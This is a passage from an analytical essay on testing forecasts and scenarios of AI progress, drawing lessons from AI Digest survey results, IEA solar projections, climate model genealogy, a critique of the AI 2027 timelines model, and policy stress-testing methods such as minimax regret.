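A survey by the website AI Digest collected forecasts for the end of 2025 from 421 people. Epoch AI analysed the results together with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project. Most forecasters had some experience in AI, usually five years or less. The group expected fast progress, with half predicting that by 2030 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people.

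The last column gives the share of respondents whose 80% range contained the result. That share should average about 80% over many questions if the group is well calibrated.

| Question | Level when the survey began | Median forecast | Result | Ranges containing the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research tasks; 1 is a strong human solution) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software problems) | 72% | 88% | 81% | 87% |
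| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 86% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 77% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 58% |
| Americans who name technology as the country's main problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% | 73% |

The forecasts for RE-Bench and FrontierMath were almost exact. Some forecasters expected the Cybench tasks to be hard, and many thought companies would avoid reporting high scores that made their models look dangerous. Forecasters correctly reasoned that companies were working hard to improve their SWE-bench Verified scores, but those scores rose less than expected.

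The largest error was underestimating revenue. The revenue figure in the survey was a few months old, but that explains only part of the error. Many respondents expected revenue to grow two- or threefold in a year, and it grew almost fivefold. Even threefold growth from the correct starting point of $6.4 billion would have given only $19.2 billion.

The ranges look reasonably well calibrated, with an average of 77% across the seven questions. But everyone forecast the same seven results, so this is much closer to seven tests than to hundreds.

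The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of four dangers from its models. The persuasion question had no result because OpenAI removed that category during the year. For the other three, the median forecasts were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting autonomously and 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three. The forecasts' average Brier score was 0.515, slightly worse than the 0.5 from answering 50% each time, because of the low forecast for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Three results are too few to tell us much about the forecasters' skill.

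### Did different groups make the same mistakes?

Experts have underestimated progress on AI benchmarks more often than they have overestimated it. In *Futures of Intelligence*, Wesney (2026) describes an analysis of benchmark milestones from 2022 to 2025, which found that both specialists and superforecasters systematically underestimated progress. The Forecasting Research Institute concluded in 2026 that its median expert still appeared to be substantially underestimating progress. The AI Digest respondents expected much faster progress than most experts and came closer, but their median forecast was still too low on four of the five benchmarks.

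The exceptions show that adding a few years of progress to every forecast would not reliably correct it. *AI 2027* and the AI Digest survey both overestimated scores on SWE-bench Verified and underestimated revenue, though *AI 2027* underestimated revenue only slightly. According to *situational awareness a two year scorecard*, the 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness* instead overestimated revenue, which on figures from spring 2026 was well below the $100 billion a year the series had sketched. Revenue can grow almost fivefold in a year, so a few months may be enough to overturn that verdict.

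In 2026 several groups were surprised by how much acceleration METR reported at Anthropic. According to Zvi, METR's staff had not expected to find much, and the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up this year of only 1.15 to 1.3 times. The AI Futures Project's models assigned a very low probability to METR's result. These people read and comment on each other's work, so they probably shared one mistake. If METR's estimate turned out to be too high, they would also have shared a mistake, because they would all have revised their views in response to a single report.

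### Why good forecasts for next year don't validate claims about 2030

People who disagree about 2030 can make almost identical forecasts for next year. Suppose one forecaster expects the length of tasks AI can complete to double every four months. Another expects the first doubling to take four months and each later one to take 10% less time than the one before. They predict an eightfold and a tenfold increase after one year, a difference well within the measurement error, so a year of accurate forecasts would support both about equally. But they predict a 500-fold and an almost four-million-fold increase after three years.

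In the AI Digest survey, respondents who expected machines to outperform people at everything by 2030 did about as well on the benchmark questions as those who expected it later. The second group scored slightly better, but the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.39). The results for 2025 therefore gave almost no reason to prefer one group's view of 2030.

Epoch AI contrasts Lifland with Ege Erdil, co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, who expects human-level AI to take decades. A crucial difference between them is how strongly they take rising benchmark scores as evidence of progress towards such AI. If both correctly predict the same scores, the results won't show who is right about progress towards human-level AI.

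Forecasters correctly predicted that AI would exceed the human reference score on RE-Bench by the end of 2025, but companies had not automated AI research by then. The benchmark consists of seven tidy problems with quick feedback, while real research involves many parallel tasks and millions of lines of code, so a high score can greatly overstate how much research AI can automate.

Nearly all the variance in economists' growth forecasts came from uncertainty and disagreement about how a given level of AI would affect growth, so most of that variance would remain even if economists knew exactly how capable AI would be in 2030. A team with an excellent record of forecasting benchmark results has therefore shown skill at the part of the problem that matters less to a finance ministry.

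Forecasts of effects that people can check within a year or two would be a better test. The UK's "Slow Burn" and "Open Frontier" scenarios have the same AI capability but different job losses, so no benchmark can show which is more accurate. The Government Office for Science could publish the employment figures it would expect in each scenario for 2027 and 2028, for example in customer service or junior programming. It could then find out well before 2030 which of its assumptions about jobs was closer to what happened.

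## Scenario records in energy, climate and world modelling

Energy agencies and climate researchers have published scenarios for decades, and several institutions have often described the same quantity. Comparing these scenarios with what happened shows how good a guide agreement between institutions has been.

### Solar power

The International Energy Agency expected solar capacity to grow by 16% to 32% a year between 1998 and 2010. It grew by 38% a year on average, according to *Why solar keeps being underestimated* (Creutzig, 2017). Growth of 38% a year multiplies capacity by 25 in a decade, compared with almost six for growth of 19%, a rate within the forecast range.

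The solar figures in later editions of the IEA's annual World Energy Outlook were also too low. The table uses figures from Energi og Klima's *Why IEA still misses out on the solar expansion* and pv magazine's *IEA versus the reality of solar PV*. The 2025 outcomes come from IEA data in PV Tech's *Global solar PV additions exceed 600GW in 2025, says IEA*. A gigawatt (GW) is roughly the output of one large nuclear reactor.

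| Edition and scenario | Projection | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 2016, strong climate policy | 2,108 GW installed in 2040 | Reached around the end of 2024 |
| 2018, existing and planned policies | 90 GW added a year by 2035 | Over 600 GW added in 2025 |
| 2022, existing and planned policies | About 1,490 GW installed in 2025 (interpolated) | About 2,800 GW |
| 2022, net zero emissions by 2050 | Additions peak at 657 GW a year in 2040 | Already near that level in 2025 |

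Creutzig found that projections by a German government advisory council and by Greenpeace were also too low, although Greenpeace campaigns for renewable energy. But Vorrath reports in *Renewable energy boom underestimated by nearly all* that only Greenpeace's most aggressive projections came close.

Commercial forecasters did no better. In 2019 the consultancy Wood Mackenzie expected annual solar installations to reach no more than 125 GW in any year to 2024. The world installed about 135 GW in 2020, despite the pandemic, according to PV Tech's *IEA may still underestimate solar despite forecast revisions* (2021). The IEA's 2019 forecast was less cautious than Wood Mackenzie's, averaging about 140 GW a year by the calculation in PV Tech's *Is the IEA continuing to downplay global solar growth?*

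For 2025, the International Renewable Energy Agency's 2019 reference case implied about 1,020 GW of installed capacity, the research firm BloombergNEF's 2020 outlook about 1,530 GW, and a Greenpeace scenario 2,000 GW. Differences in how these institutions measure capacity can't explain most of the gap between their figures and the actual 2,800 GW. A 2017 scenario from LUT University in Finland for an entirely renewable power system had about 3,500 GW, which was too high but closer than any of the others.

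A reader in 2020 who trusted the cluster of scenarios over LUT's outlier would have chosen the less accurate forecast for 2025. But LUT's success in 2025 doesn't make its 2019 scenario reliable for 2030. That scenario has almost 13,000 GW of solar capacity by 2030, which would require adding about 2,000 GW of panels a year, more than three times the amount added in 2025.

### Why the forecasters missed together

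Much of the error came from cost assumptions. Creutzig writes that solar modules became about 23% cheaper each time installed capacity doubled, and that many models underestimated this learning effect. According to Energi og Klima, the IEA's model assumed costs that were too high and therefore projected few installations, which left little learning in the model to bring costs down.

Koomey points out in *A quick investigation of solar PV projections* that flat panel sales are hard to reconcile with learning. Suppose the world has 400 GW of panels and adds 100 GW a year for 20 years. Capacity grows sixfold, or about 2.6 doublings, and panel costs fall by about half at Creutzig's rate. The projection therefore assumes that annual demand would not rise even if the price halved.

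Boston University's *Signs of Hope?* notes that modellers also held existing policies fixed in their baseline projections, while governments in the United States and elsewhere kept adding support for renewables. This assumption pushes every institution's baseline in the same direction.

Some of the agreement between scenario sets came from copying. Creutzig writes that modellers often calibrate the scenarios used by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research, to those of the IEA. When both sets showed solar staying small, the IPCC scenarios therefore added little independent evidence.

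Outside review didn't solve the problem either. Almost 200 people reviewed the 2016 Outlook, but Energi og Klima complains that the IEA published neither their comments nor its responses. Readers therefore can't tell whether the reviewers missed the error or the IEA overruled them.

Agreement among models can also understate how uncertain the future is. *Will national renewable costs continue declining?* (2026) compares probabilistic forecasts of solar and wind costs with the costs in integrated assessment models, which combine the economy, energy and climate. The forecasts have a much wider spread. Even so, the study's own model overestimates past solar costs in every country shown.

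### "Not a forecast"

The IEA has long replied that critics misread its scenarios. Carbon Brief's *Solar surge will send coal power tumbling by 2030, IEA data reveals* quotes the agency's 2024 Outlook as stating that "none of the scenarios should be viewed as a forecast". The scenarios describe what would follow from a given set of policies, and governments can change those policies, partly because they dislike the projected result.

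This is a fair answer to anyone who says the 2025 figures refute the 2018 scenario. If a scenario assumes that policies stay the same and they don't, events haven't tested it. But the answer doesn't cover the whole record. The IEA also publishes five-year market forecasts, and Carbon Brief's *How have IEA renewable forecasts changed* found that these consistently underestimated renewables too. *IEA's renewables forecast grows 76% in two years after 'largest ever' revision* (Gabbatiss, 2022) reports that by 2022 the agency was forecasting 76% more growth in renewables than it had two years earlier. Its scenarios with strong climate policy also had too little solar, so cautious assumptions about policy can't be the only cause. Koomey also objects to the conditional claim itself, since panels should get cheaper even under constant policies.

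The IEA gave a fuller defence in *Is exponential growth of solar PV the obvious conclusion?*, written after the 2018 Outlook. Annual installations had been growing by 27% a year. At that rate, they would pass 200 GW in 2020 and 2,100 GW in 2030, which the IEA considered far beyond what governments planned or builders had ever managed. The extrapolation was much too high for 2020. But from 97 GW in 2017, it gives about 650 GW for 2025, close to what the world installed.

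Not every steep trend continues as solar's did. The IEA gave the counterexample of onshore wind, where annual additions fell from 65 GW in 2015 to 44 GW in 2017 even as costs declined. Pielke's *Hits and Misses* (2025) reports that nuclear power has trailed all the IEA's goal-based scenarios since 2010. Forecasters can also overcorrect. The Breakthrough Institute's *Solar Power* found that the US government's energy statisticians had swung from optimism about solar to strong pessimism and back since 1979.

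The same Outlooks' projections of total energy demand were largely accurate, according to a pv magazine article by Gabriel Lopez, Dominik Keiner and Christian Breyer, who examined the editions from 1993 to 2022. All three work at LUT, the source of the rival solar scenarios, so they have no obvious reason to favour the IEA. Total demand grew almost in a straight line, which makes it far easier to project than a technology that starts tiny and doubles every few years. AI capability and the revenue of AI companies have so far grown more like solar.

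The IEA's 2025 Outlook includes a scenario in which annual solar additions stay near their 2024 level, averaging about 540 GW to 2035, pv magazine reports. That projection may prove accurate, but this would not make the projections in earlier editions correct.

### Carbon dioxide emissions

Scenarios for global emissions have a better record. Pedersen, Santos and colleagues (2021), in *An assessment of the performance of scenarios against historical global emissions*, compared four generations of scenarios used by the IPCC, from 1990, 1992, 2000 and the 2010s, with actual emissions up to 2018. Emissions from fossil fuels and industry grew by 1.7% a year after 1990. They stayed within the range of the last three generations, usually near the middle, but left the range of the 1990 set after 2000 because that set had no high-emission scenario.

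The test was easier for the later sets. The 1992 set covered 28 years of the comparison, but the most recent one covered only about 15, and its writers already knew what had happened in the earlier years. Pedersen and colleagues suggest this knowledge may be one reason the lower ends of the ranges moved up.

To compare scenarios across generations, researchers sorted them into five families by storyline, such as "middle of the road" and "rapid growth". The labels are a poor guide to emissions. The "rapid growth" family includes one scenario with very high emissions over the century and another with low emissions, because its economy switches to clean energy. The family closest to global trends also depends on the generation. It was "middle of the road" in the 1992 set, but "global sustainability" in the 2000 set, which has no middle-of-the-road storyline.

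Growth rates can also mislead when they are averaged over different periods. The middle-of-the-road scenarios average 0.8% to 1.3% a year between 1990 and 2100, and the fossil-fuelled rapid-growth ones 1.5% to 1.8%. The observed rate of 1.7% fits the middle scenarios well over the years for which there are data, because those scenarios grow faster early in the century than late. Comparing it with the averages to 2100 would suggest instead that the world was on the highest path.

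The global result was good partly because regional errors cancelled out. The 1992 and 2000 sets underestimated growth in emissions outside the OECD, and the sets generally overestimated emissions within it. The global total was a good guide for governments planning for warming, but the regional figures misled any that used them to plan for trade in coal. AI scenarios could likewise get total employment right while making opposite errors about the number of jobs for programmers and nurses.

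Short comparisons also produced false alarms. Emissions grew quickly from 1999 to 2012, and in 2007 some researchers argued that they were growing faster than in most of the fossil-intensive scenarios. Growth then fell below 1% a year between 2013 and 2016, and emissions returned to the middle of the scenario range. Earlier critics had argued that the scenarios were too high. Anyone who judges AI scenarios by one fast or slow year could make the same mistake.

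### The dispute over RCP8.5

The highest pathway in the IPCC's recent scenarios, RCP8.5, is named after the 8.5 watts per square metre of extra heating it reaches by 2100. It assumes a huge expansion of coal. Many studies of climate damage have used it, often to represent a future without climate policy.

Pielke calls the continued use of RCP8.5 a scandal. He points out that the IEA's Outlooks for 2006 to 2008 also projected a massive increase in coal power, but that the agency had cut its projection substantially by 2010, a year before RCP8.5 appeared in a journal. In his view, energy modellers already knew that extreme coal futures were no longer plausible. The IEA's projections and RCP8.5 had agreed about coal for a while, but only the IEA, which updated its projections every year, corrected the mistake quickly.

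The climate scientist Christopher Schwalm and colleagues defended the emissions pathway RCP8.5 in 2020. They found that total carbon dioxide emissions from 2005 to 2020 were within 1% of the pathway, and argued that it remained useful for planning until mid-century. Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters replied that the match depended on emissions from land use, such as deforestation, and that fossil fuel emissions were below the pathway. Other defenders note that thawing permafrost and weaker natural carbon sinks could add to warming, so the world might reach similar temperatures with lower emissions.

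The evidence favours the critics on what to expect in 2100. Pedersen, van Vuuren and colleagues (2020), in *Variability in historical emissions trends suggests a need for a wide range*, concluded that high-emission futures look increasingly unlikely if emissions keep tracking the middle of the range. RCP8.5 is still useful to an engineer testing whether a dam would survive extreme warming. But people treated this severe test as the expected future, which was easy to do because the pathways came without likelihoods. The UK's "Take-Off" scenario could be misread in the same way.

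### The Limits to Growth

*The Limits to Growth* (1972) used a computer model called World3 to simulate population, industry, food, resources and pollution until 2100. It ran the model under different assumptions, and several of the resulting scenarios end in collapse.

In 2008 the Australian researcher Graham Turner compared 30 years of data with three of the scenarios in *The Limits to Growth*. The data best fitted the "standard run", in which scarce resources cause a collapse in the 21st century. The other two scenarios were one of rapid technological progress and one in which society deliberately stabilises population and consumption.

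*Update to limits to growth* (Herrington, 2021) repeated the comparison with newer data and added a fourth scenario, which starts with twice the resources and collapses because of pollution instead of scarcity. This scenario and the technological one now fitted best, and the stabilised world fitted worst. Growth stops within about a decade in both of the best-fitting scenarios, but only the pollution scenario then collapses, while the technological one has milder declines.

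The best-fitting scenario changed between the two studies, partly because Turner hadn't tested the one that later fit well. Herrington also found that the differences between scenarios were rarely big and sometimes insignificant, which makes them a weak basis for choosing between collapse and a mild decline.

Levins's growth equation, in which a population x grows at a rate r until it nears a limit K, shows why such scenarios are hard to tell apart early on. If two worlds start at x = 1 with the same r but have limits K of 20 and 40, the first reaches 1.90 and the second 1.95 by the time unlimited growth would have doubled x. They reach 9.1 and 11.6 by the time unlimited growth would have multiplied x by 16, and the second eventually becomes twice as large as the first. While x is small, the data contain almost no information about K, however carefully people measure x.

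World3's scenarios share their equations and most of their history, and many of the assumptions that differ between them start to matter only near a limit. A good fit during the growth phase therefore supports what the scenarios have in common, but provides little evidence about which limit comes first or whether technology can move it. AI scenarios that differ over when data or electricity will run out have the same problem.

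### Family trees for climate models

Climate researchers have gone furthest in measuring how much their sources depend on each other. Dozens of institutes run climate models, but they borrow each other's code, and some submit several versions of one model. For a long time, reports still averaged the models' results with equal weights.

Masson and Knutti (2011), in *Climate model genealogy*, measured how much each pair of models differed in simulated temperature or rainfall patterns, then built a tree by grouping the closest models and then the closest groups. Models from the same institution appeared next to each other in the tree, as did successive versions of a model and models that shared an atmospheric component. Knutti, Masson and Gettelman (2013) built a similar tree for the next generation in *Climate model genealogy: Generation CMIP5 and how we got there*. The new models agreed better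 with observations, but most were closely tied to their predecessors, so when a new generation confirms an old result, the confirmation is only partly independent.

Researchers separate shared errors from shared accuracy by subtracting the observed climate from each model's output and comparing what remains. In 2011 Christopher Pennell and Thomas Reichler did this for 24 models and found that they were equivalent to only about eight independent ones. Under the formula for the effective number of sources, an average error correlation of only 0.09 would produce that reduction.

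In *Climate model code genealogy and its relation to climate feedbacks and sensitivity*, Kuma et al. (2022) used publications and online records to reconstruct the code ancestry of 167 models. Eos reports that these fall into 12 main families and that models within a family tend to give similar estimates of important climate properties. Weighting the models by ancestry partly reconciled differences between the averages of separate model collections. Some of the apparent change between model generations may therefore be due to which families submitted more models.

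Sanderson, Knutti and Caldwell, in *A Representative Democracy to reduce interdependency in a multi-model ensemble*, developed a way to stop duplicated code from counting several times. In a later version of the scheme, the weight of model i is proportional to

exp(−Dᵢ²/σ_D²) / [1 + Σ exp(−Sᵢⱼ²/σ_S²)]

where Dᵢ is the model's distance from observations, Sᵢⱼ is its distance from another model j, and the sum runs over all the other models. The two σ values set how quickly weight falls with error and how close two models must be to count as related. The numerator rewards accuracy, and the denominator shares out weight among near-copies.

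Suppose five models are equally accurate. Three are copies that project 4°C of warming, and two unrelated models project 3°C. The plain average is 3.6°C. Each copy is at distance zero from the other two, so the denominator of its weight is 3, and it gets a third of the weight of an unrelated model. The weighted average is (4 + 3 + 3)/3, or about 3.3°C.

In 2020, Lukas Brunner and colleagues weighted 33 recent climate models by performance and independence. For a scenario with very high emissions, this lowered the average projected warming between 1995–2014 and 2081–2100 from 4.1°C to 3.7°C. Most of the change came from the performance weighting, because the models that warm fastest tended to match past temperatures less well. Checking sources for accuracy can therefore matter more than removing duplicates.

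### Using these methods on AI scenarios

A researcher could build a family tree for AI scenario sets without waiting for 2030. Shared sentences, such as the OECD and UK descriptions of robots, would indicate common origins, as shared code does for climate models. Common advisers and datasets would show further links. The tree would be rougher than the climate one, because a team can borrow an idea without borrowing its wording, but it would stop readers from counting one description twice.

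Weighting AI scenarios by performance is much harder. Climate modellers can run their models over the past century and compare the results with global measurements. Their models also rest partly on physical laws, such as the conservation of energy, which will still hold in 2100. AI scenario sets can be compared with at most a few years of outcomes. No known law requires AI progress to follow METR's trend, and the link between AI capability and employment may change as firms reorganise. Forecasters also can't test a narrative scenario by starting it in 1990, because they already know what happened next.

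Solar is the closer comparison, since its growth also depended on investment, policy and falling costs. Institutions repeated one error about solar for more than a decade despite having long data series, but the data made the error visible. The IEA published the same quantity in the same units every year, so the researcher Auke Hoekstra could plot each edition against actual installations in a single chart. Nobody can yet draw that chart for the Government Office for Science's AI scenarios, because the office changed its list of uncertainties between 2023 and 2026 and moved the bottom of its capability scale upwards.

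## What stress tests can establish

Nobody can check forecasts for 2030 against the outcome yet, but people can examine how forecasters reached them and what would happen to plans that rely on them. A model stress test changes a forecasting model's assumptions to see whether its conclusion still holds. A policy stress test checks how a policy performs in each scenario of a set. A policy of hiring more people who can evaluate AI systems might do well in every scenario even if every model of AI progress is badly wrong.

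### Ways to test a model

A sensitivity analysis involves changing one of a model's inputs, such as a growth rate, and running the model again. If the forecast barely changes, an error in that input matters little within the model. If the forecast shifts by years, it is only as reliable as the evidence for that input.

In an independent reimplementation, a second team rebuilds the model from its published description. If the results differ, one version contains a mistake or the description left something out. In an adversarial review, a critic looks for the assumptions that support the conclusion and tries to show they are weak. The critic can challenge the choice of equation, which the other two methods usually don't test.

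*A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (June 2025) is an adversarial review of the timelines model behind *AI 2027*. Its author, titotal, a computational physicist, worked through the model's roughly 300 lines of code.

The model estimates when AI will become a "superhuman coder", able to do an AI researcher's job 30 times as fast and 30 times as cheaply. Its simpler version starts with an 80% time horizon of 15 minutes, and the first doubling takes 4.5 months. The forecasters gave about a 40% chance that later doublings would take equally long, and another 40% that each would take 10% less time than the one before. In the model, AI becomes a superhuman coder a few months after its horizon passes a threshold. Eli Lifland set the threshold at ten years of work, and fellow forecaster Nikola Jurkovic set it at a month and a half.

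### A curve that ignores its starting point

Let H₀ be the starting horizon, T₀ the first doubling time and α the fraction by which each doubling shortens. This is the same type of curve as the OECD's accelerated extrapolation. Solving that formula for the number of doublings gives the horizon after t months:

H = H₀ × (1 − αt/T₀)^(ln 2 / ln(1 − α))

With T₀ = 4.5 and α = 0.1, this becomes H₀ / (1 − t/45)^6.6. As t approaches 45 months, the horizon approaches infinity. After that, the formula gives numbers with an imaginary part. The 45 months come from T₀/α, so they don't depend on the starting horizon or the threshold.

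The table applies the equation to the two thresholds, counting a month as 167 working hours. It leaves out the model's adjustments for cost and for AI's help with research.

| Inputs | Months until AI reaches 1.5 months of work | Months until AI reaches 10 years of work |
|---|---|---|
| Central values | 29 | 37 |
| Starting horizon of 15 nanoseconds | 45 | 45 |
| First doubling takes 2.5 months | 16 | 21 |
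| First doubling takes 9 months | 59 | 74 |
| Doublings shorten by 5% | 36 | 51 |
| Doublings shorten by 15% | 24 | 28 |
| Doublings don't shorten | 45 | 73 |

Lifland's threshold is 80 times Jurkovic's, but on the accelerating curve AI reaches it only eight months later. Cutting the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds delays the result by at most 15 months. When a Reddit user made this cut in the full simulation, the most likely date was still mid-2026. The median was 2035, presumably because the simulation also includes curves on which the starting point matters.

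The forecast hardly responded to this input, which was a warning sign even though people often find such stability reassuring. AI that can't manage a microsecond of work shouldn't be four years from replacing researchers. The date instead depends heavily on T₀ and α, and the original model fixed α at 10% in every simulation.

titotal accepts that an equation that eventually breaks down can still be a good approximation for a few years. But many curves accelerate, so the forecasters needed a reason to choose this one. They suggested that going from one-week tasks to one-year tasks might be about half as hard as going from one hour to one week. Each step is roughly six doublings, so this fits a curve in which each doubling is 10% easier than the last (0.9⁶ is about 0.5). But the suggestion was a guess about how people learn, and AI may find long tasks harder because it has fewer worked examples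 of them to learn from.

They also took the shrinking delay between training and release as a sign of faster growth, when it is a reason to lower the growth estimate. Suppose a company finishes two models a year apart and releases the first after seven months and the second after one. The releases are only six months apart, so a chart based on release dates exaggerates the speed of progress.

The critique also ran part of the model backwards to 2022. The model multiplies the pace of research by a factor that grows as AI improves, even on the curve labelled "exponential". The backward run implied that AI research had become about 66% faster since 2022, whereas Jurkovic's own estimate of the speed-up from AI was between 3% and 30%.

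### Changing the equation instead of the inputs

A forecast that holds up when every input is varied may still depend on the model's structure. titotal showed this by fitting two accelerating three-parameter curves to METR's time-horizon data. The curves fit about equally well, but one gave an infinite time horizon by 2030 and the other gave a time horizon of a few months.

There were only 11 data points, so someone with a plausible reason to ignore a few could justify almost any forecast. The critique ends with six curves that illustrate this. Depending on the curve, superhuman coders arrive within a year, within about ten years, or never.

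*The practical value of flawed models* describes an outside user who had already experimented with the code. The user set the probability of the accelerating curve to about zero because it looked suspicious, but didn't notice how strange the curve was. Changing inputs in this way tests more cases with the same equation. To find out whether a conclusion depends on the equation, someone has to try a different one, as Levins did when he built a third model around a gene.

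A sensitivity analysis can also test too narrow a range. The forecasters' preferred version of the model begins with RE-Bench, METR's set of research tasks, and predicts when AI will score 1.5, their estimate of the best human performance. They assumed that scores would level off at 2.0, and reported that any ceiling from 1.75 to 2.25 gave similar results. But all of those ceilings are above 1.5, and with a ceiling of 1.4, AI would never reach the target.

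The simulation didn't use this extrapolation, which gave an 80% range from early 2026 to early 2027. Each forecaster entered a personal estimate instead, and Lifland's ran from September 2025 to January 2031. A team that rebuilt the model from its description might well have used the extrapolation, gotten different dates and discovered the problem.

The reviewer, titotal, at first wrongly claimed that the published description left out these personal estimates, then apologised because they were in one of its tables. Adversarial reviews also need checking, especially when the critic has a strong view of the conclusion.

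### The forecasters' reply and their later model

Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo paid titotal $500 for finding mistakes. They withdrew the argument about release dates and agreed that a graph they had shared did not represent the model. But they defended using judgement where data were missing, and considered the alternative curve less plausible than their own. They reported that without any built-in acceleration, the model's probability of superhuman coders arriving by the end of 2027 was still above 10%.

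That result supports their claim that 2027 was a serious possibility, but only for someone who accepts the rest of the model, including the speed-up from AI helping with research. The disagreement over the curve continued. As titotal pointed out, the central values imply that AI would advance from 1,000-year tasks to 10,000-year tasks in about five weeks. Computing power, data and staff would hardly change in that time, and the model counts AI's help with research separately, so it is hard to see what would cause such a jump.

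Outside readers disagreed about how much to demand of such a model. *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* argues that titotal's insistence on matching past data goes too far in several places. I agree that a forecast of something unprecedented has to go beyond the data somewhere, but readers should know where it does.

One commenter said that a forecast from well-regarded people who found equations to match their intuitions is a different kind of evidence from a simple extrapolation of data. Lifland accepted that he had probably fitted some inputs to his existing beliefs, though he and Kokotajlo had also changed their views because of the model. A reader who treats the forecasters' judgement and their model as two separate reasons to expect AI in 2027 therefore counts much of the same judgement twice.

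By the time the critique appeared, Lifland had released a version of the model that varied α. It gave medians of 2029 and 2030 for superhuman coders, and a 25% to 40% chance that they would arrive by the end of 2027. In December, AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding about three to five years later than the earlier model had. A significant part of the change came from expecting AI to help less before full automation.

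Repairing a model doesn't guarantee a more accurate forecast. The project's 2026 models still gave the acceleration at Anthropic a very low probability. The critique showed that the published argument for 2027 was weak, which is a good reason to rely on it less, but didn't show that AI would take longer.

If *AI 2027* and the OECD's "Progress Accelerates" both reach extremely capable AI before the end of 2030, that may be partly because they use the same type of curve.

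### Who tests the influential models?

Almost a million people visited the *AI 2027* website within a few weeks, while titotal checked its model as a spare-time project. Other models have had less independent scrutiny. Sarma and colleagues found that most influential models of progress towards AGI come from single teams or individuals, and that independent researchers had not systematically tried to reproduce their results, find coding errors or test other assumptions.

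Many people criticized Cotra's model thoughtfully, but few built rivals to it. Estimates of the brain's computation, one of its inputs, differ by orders of magnitude. If the computing power used for training grows fourfold a year, a thousandfold error in the required amount shifts the forecast date by five years. People who start with different views of the brain can therefore run the same model and still disagree about the date.

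RAND's review recommends testing these models as rigorously as researchers test climate and economic models. Critics would challenge the core assumptions, modellers would publish sensitivity analyses, and both would keep comparing predictions with results. Testers would be independent of AI companies and spread across institutions such as universities, governments and civil society groups, so that testing continues if one institution stops. Sarma and colleagues also want more econometricians, cognitive scientists and historians of technology to take part.

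The last proposal may be the most useful for comparing scenario sets, since testers without industry ties may still think like the forecasters. An economist who has never found METR's trend convincing is more likely to question the choice of equation used to extend it.

### Testing a policy across scenarios

The Government Office for Science tells officials to test a proposed policy against all five of its scenarios. For each scenario, they ask what would help or hinder the policy, who would gain or lose, and what the government should start, stop or change now. Actions that help in several scenarios may deserve priority.

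Officials can then add shocks. A policy they expect to work might fail, for example because nobody can check a general AI system in every possible use. Or something unexpected might happen, such as every country supporting the same safety standards.

The exercise needs no probabilities and can reveal a weakness in an afternoon. But five scenarios include very few of the possible combinations of circumstances, and a policy can fail in one they leave out. Robust decision making is a method of searching systematically for such failures. Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes of RAND set out the approach in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003).

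Analysts start with a plan and define what counts as failure. They simulate the plan in hundreds or thousands of futures, each with a different combination of uncertain inputs, and look for simple conditions that the failures share. Then they change the plan and search again.

A hypothetical scheme can retrain 200,000 workers a year. It passes in a scenario where 100,000 people lose their jobs each year and 60% of them apply, because they need only 60,000 places. It also passes in a scenario where 400,000 lose their jobs each year and 40% apply, because they need 160,000.

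A search might cover five levels of job loss, from 100,000 to 500,000, and four application rates, from 20% to 80%. Demand exceeds 200,000 in five of the 20 combinations. All five have at least 300,000 job losses and an application rate of at least 60%, and only one other combination meets both conditions. Officials could use this result to plan to add places once job losses pass 250,000, then test the revised plan.

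As with counts of scenarios, five failures in 20 don't mean a 25% chance of failure. The search also can't find failures that the simulation leaves out. If the simulation assumes that everyone who finishes the course finds work, it will never show that the scheme trains people for jobs that AI soon takes over. Analysts who use a simulation to test a policy therefore need to stress-test the simulation too.

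### When the safest policy depends on the scenarios

A policy's regret in a scenario is how far its score falls below the best available policy's score in that scenario. One cautious rule is to choose the policy with the smallest maximum regret. The scores below are invented, and higher is better.

| Policy | Slow progress | Continued progress | Accelerated progress | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
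| A | 80 | 50 | 10 | 60 |
| B | 65 | 60 | 45 | 25 |
| C | 40 | 55 | 70 | 40 |

The best scores are 80 if progress slows, 60 if it continues and 70 if it accelerates. Policy A has its largest regret if progress accelerates, when it scores 10 instead of 70. Policy B is never more than 25 points below the best score, so it is the safest choice.

Without the slow scenario, C's largest regret falls to 5, while A's and B's stay at 60 and 25. Policy C becomes the safest choice without any new information about AI.

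The rule doesn't need probabilities, but leaving out a scenario has the same effect as treating it as impossible. If slow progress has a 30% chance, Policy C has a higher average score than B only if the chance of acceleration is above about 37%. If slow progress is impossible, a 17% chance of acceleration is enough.

Comparing policies by their largest regret avoids double-counting similar scenarios when scenario sets overlap. Across the three scenarios, B has the highest average score, at 57 against 55 for C. Adding a near-copy of the accelerated scenario from a second institution would raise C's average to 59 and lower B's to 54, but leave every policy's largest regret unchanged. Pooling the OECD and UK sets and counting the scenarios in which a policy works is therefore more exposed to copying than comparing largest regrets.

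However, the rule's result depends on which policies are compared. Adding a reckless policy D that scores 0, 0 and 120 raises B's largest regret to 75 and C's to 50, because D scores much higher than both if progress accelerates. Policy C then becomes the safest choice under the rule, even if no sensible official would consider D.

The UK's Department of Health and Social Care left out the slower scenarios when it adapted the 2026 set. According to the Government Office for Science, the department saw the strategic question as how the UK would deploy advanced AI, govern it and capture its value. It considered the other three scenarios most relevant because they would reveal pressures and trade-offs across the health system. It extended them further into the future and asked clinicians, regulators and others whether they were credible and complete.

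Suppose the department then cut training places for radiologists because AI read most scans in all three scenarios. If progress slowed as in "Slow Burn", hospitals could be short of specialists for years, since new ones take a long time to train. The department would have seen this risk if it had used all five scenarios, as the published guidance advises, instead of only three.

The department's choice is partly defensible. Sarma and colleagues write that preparing for harder scenarios often produces tools that also work in easier ones. This is plausible for expertise in evaluating AI, which a health service could use however fast AI progresses. It doesn't apply to decisions that are hard to reverse, such as letting staff go in the expectation that AI will soon replace them.

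### Testing a policy against one detailed story

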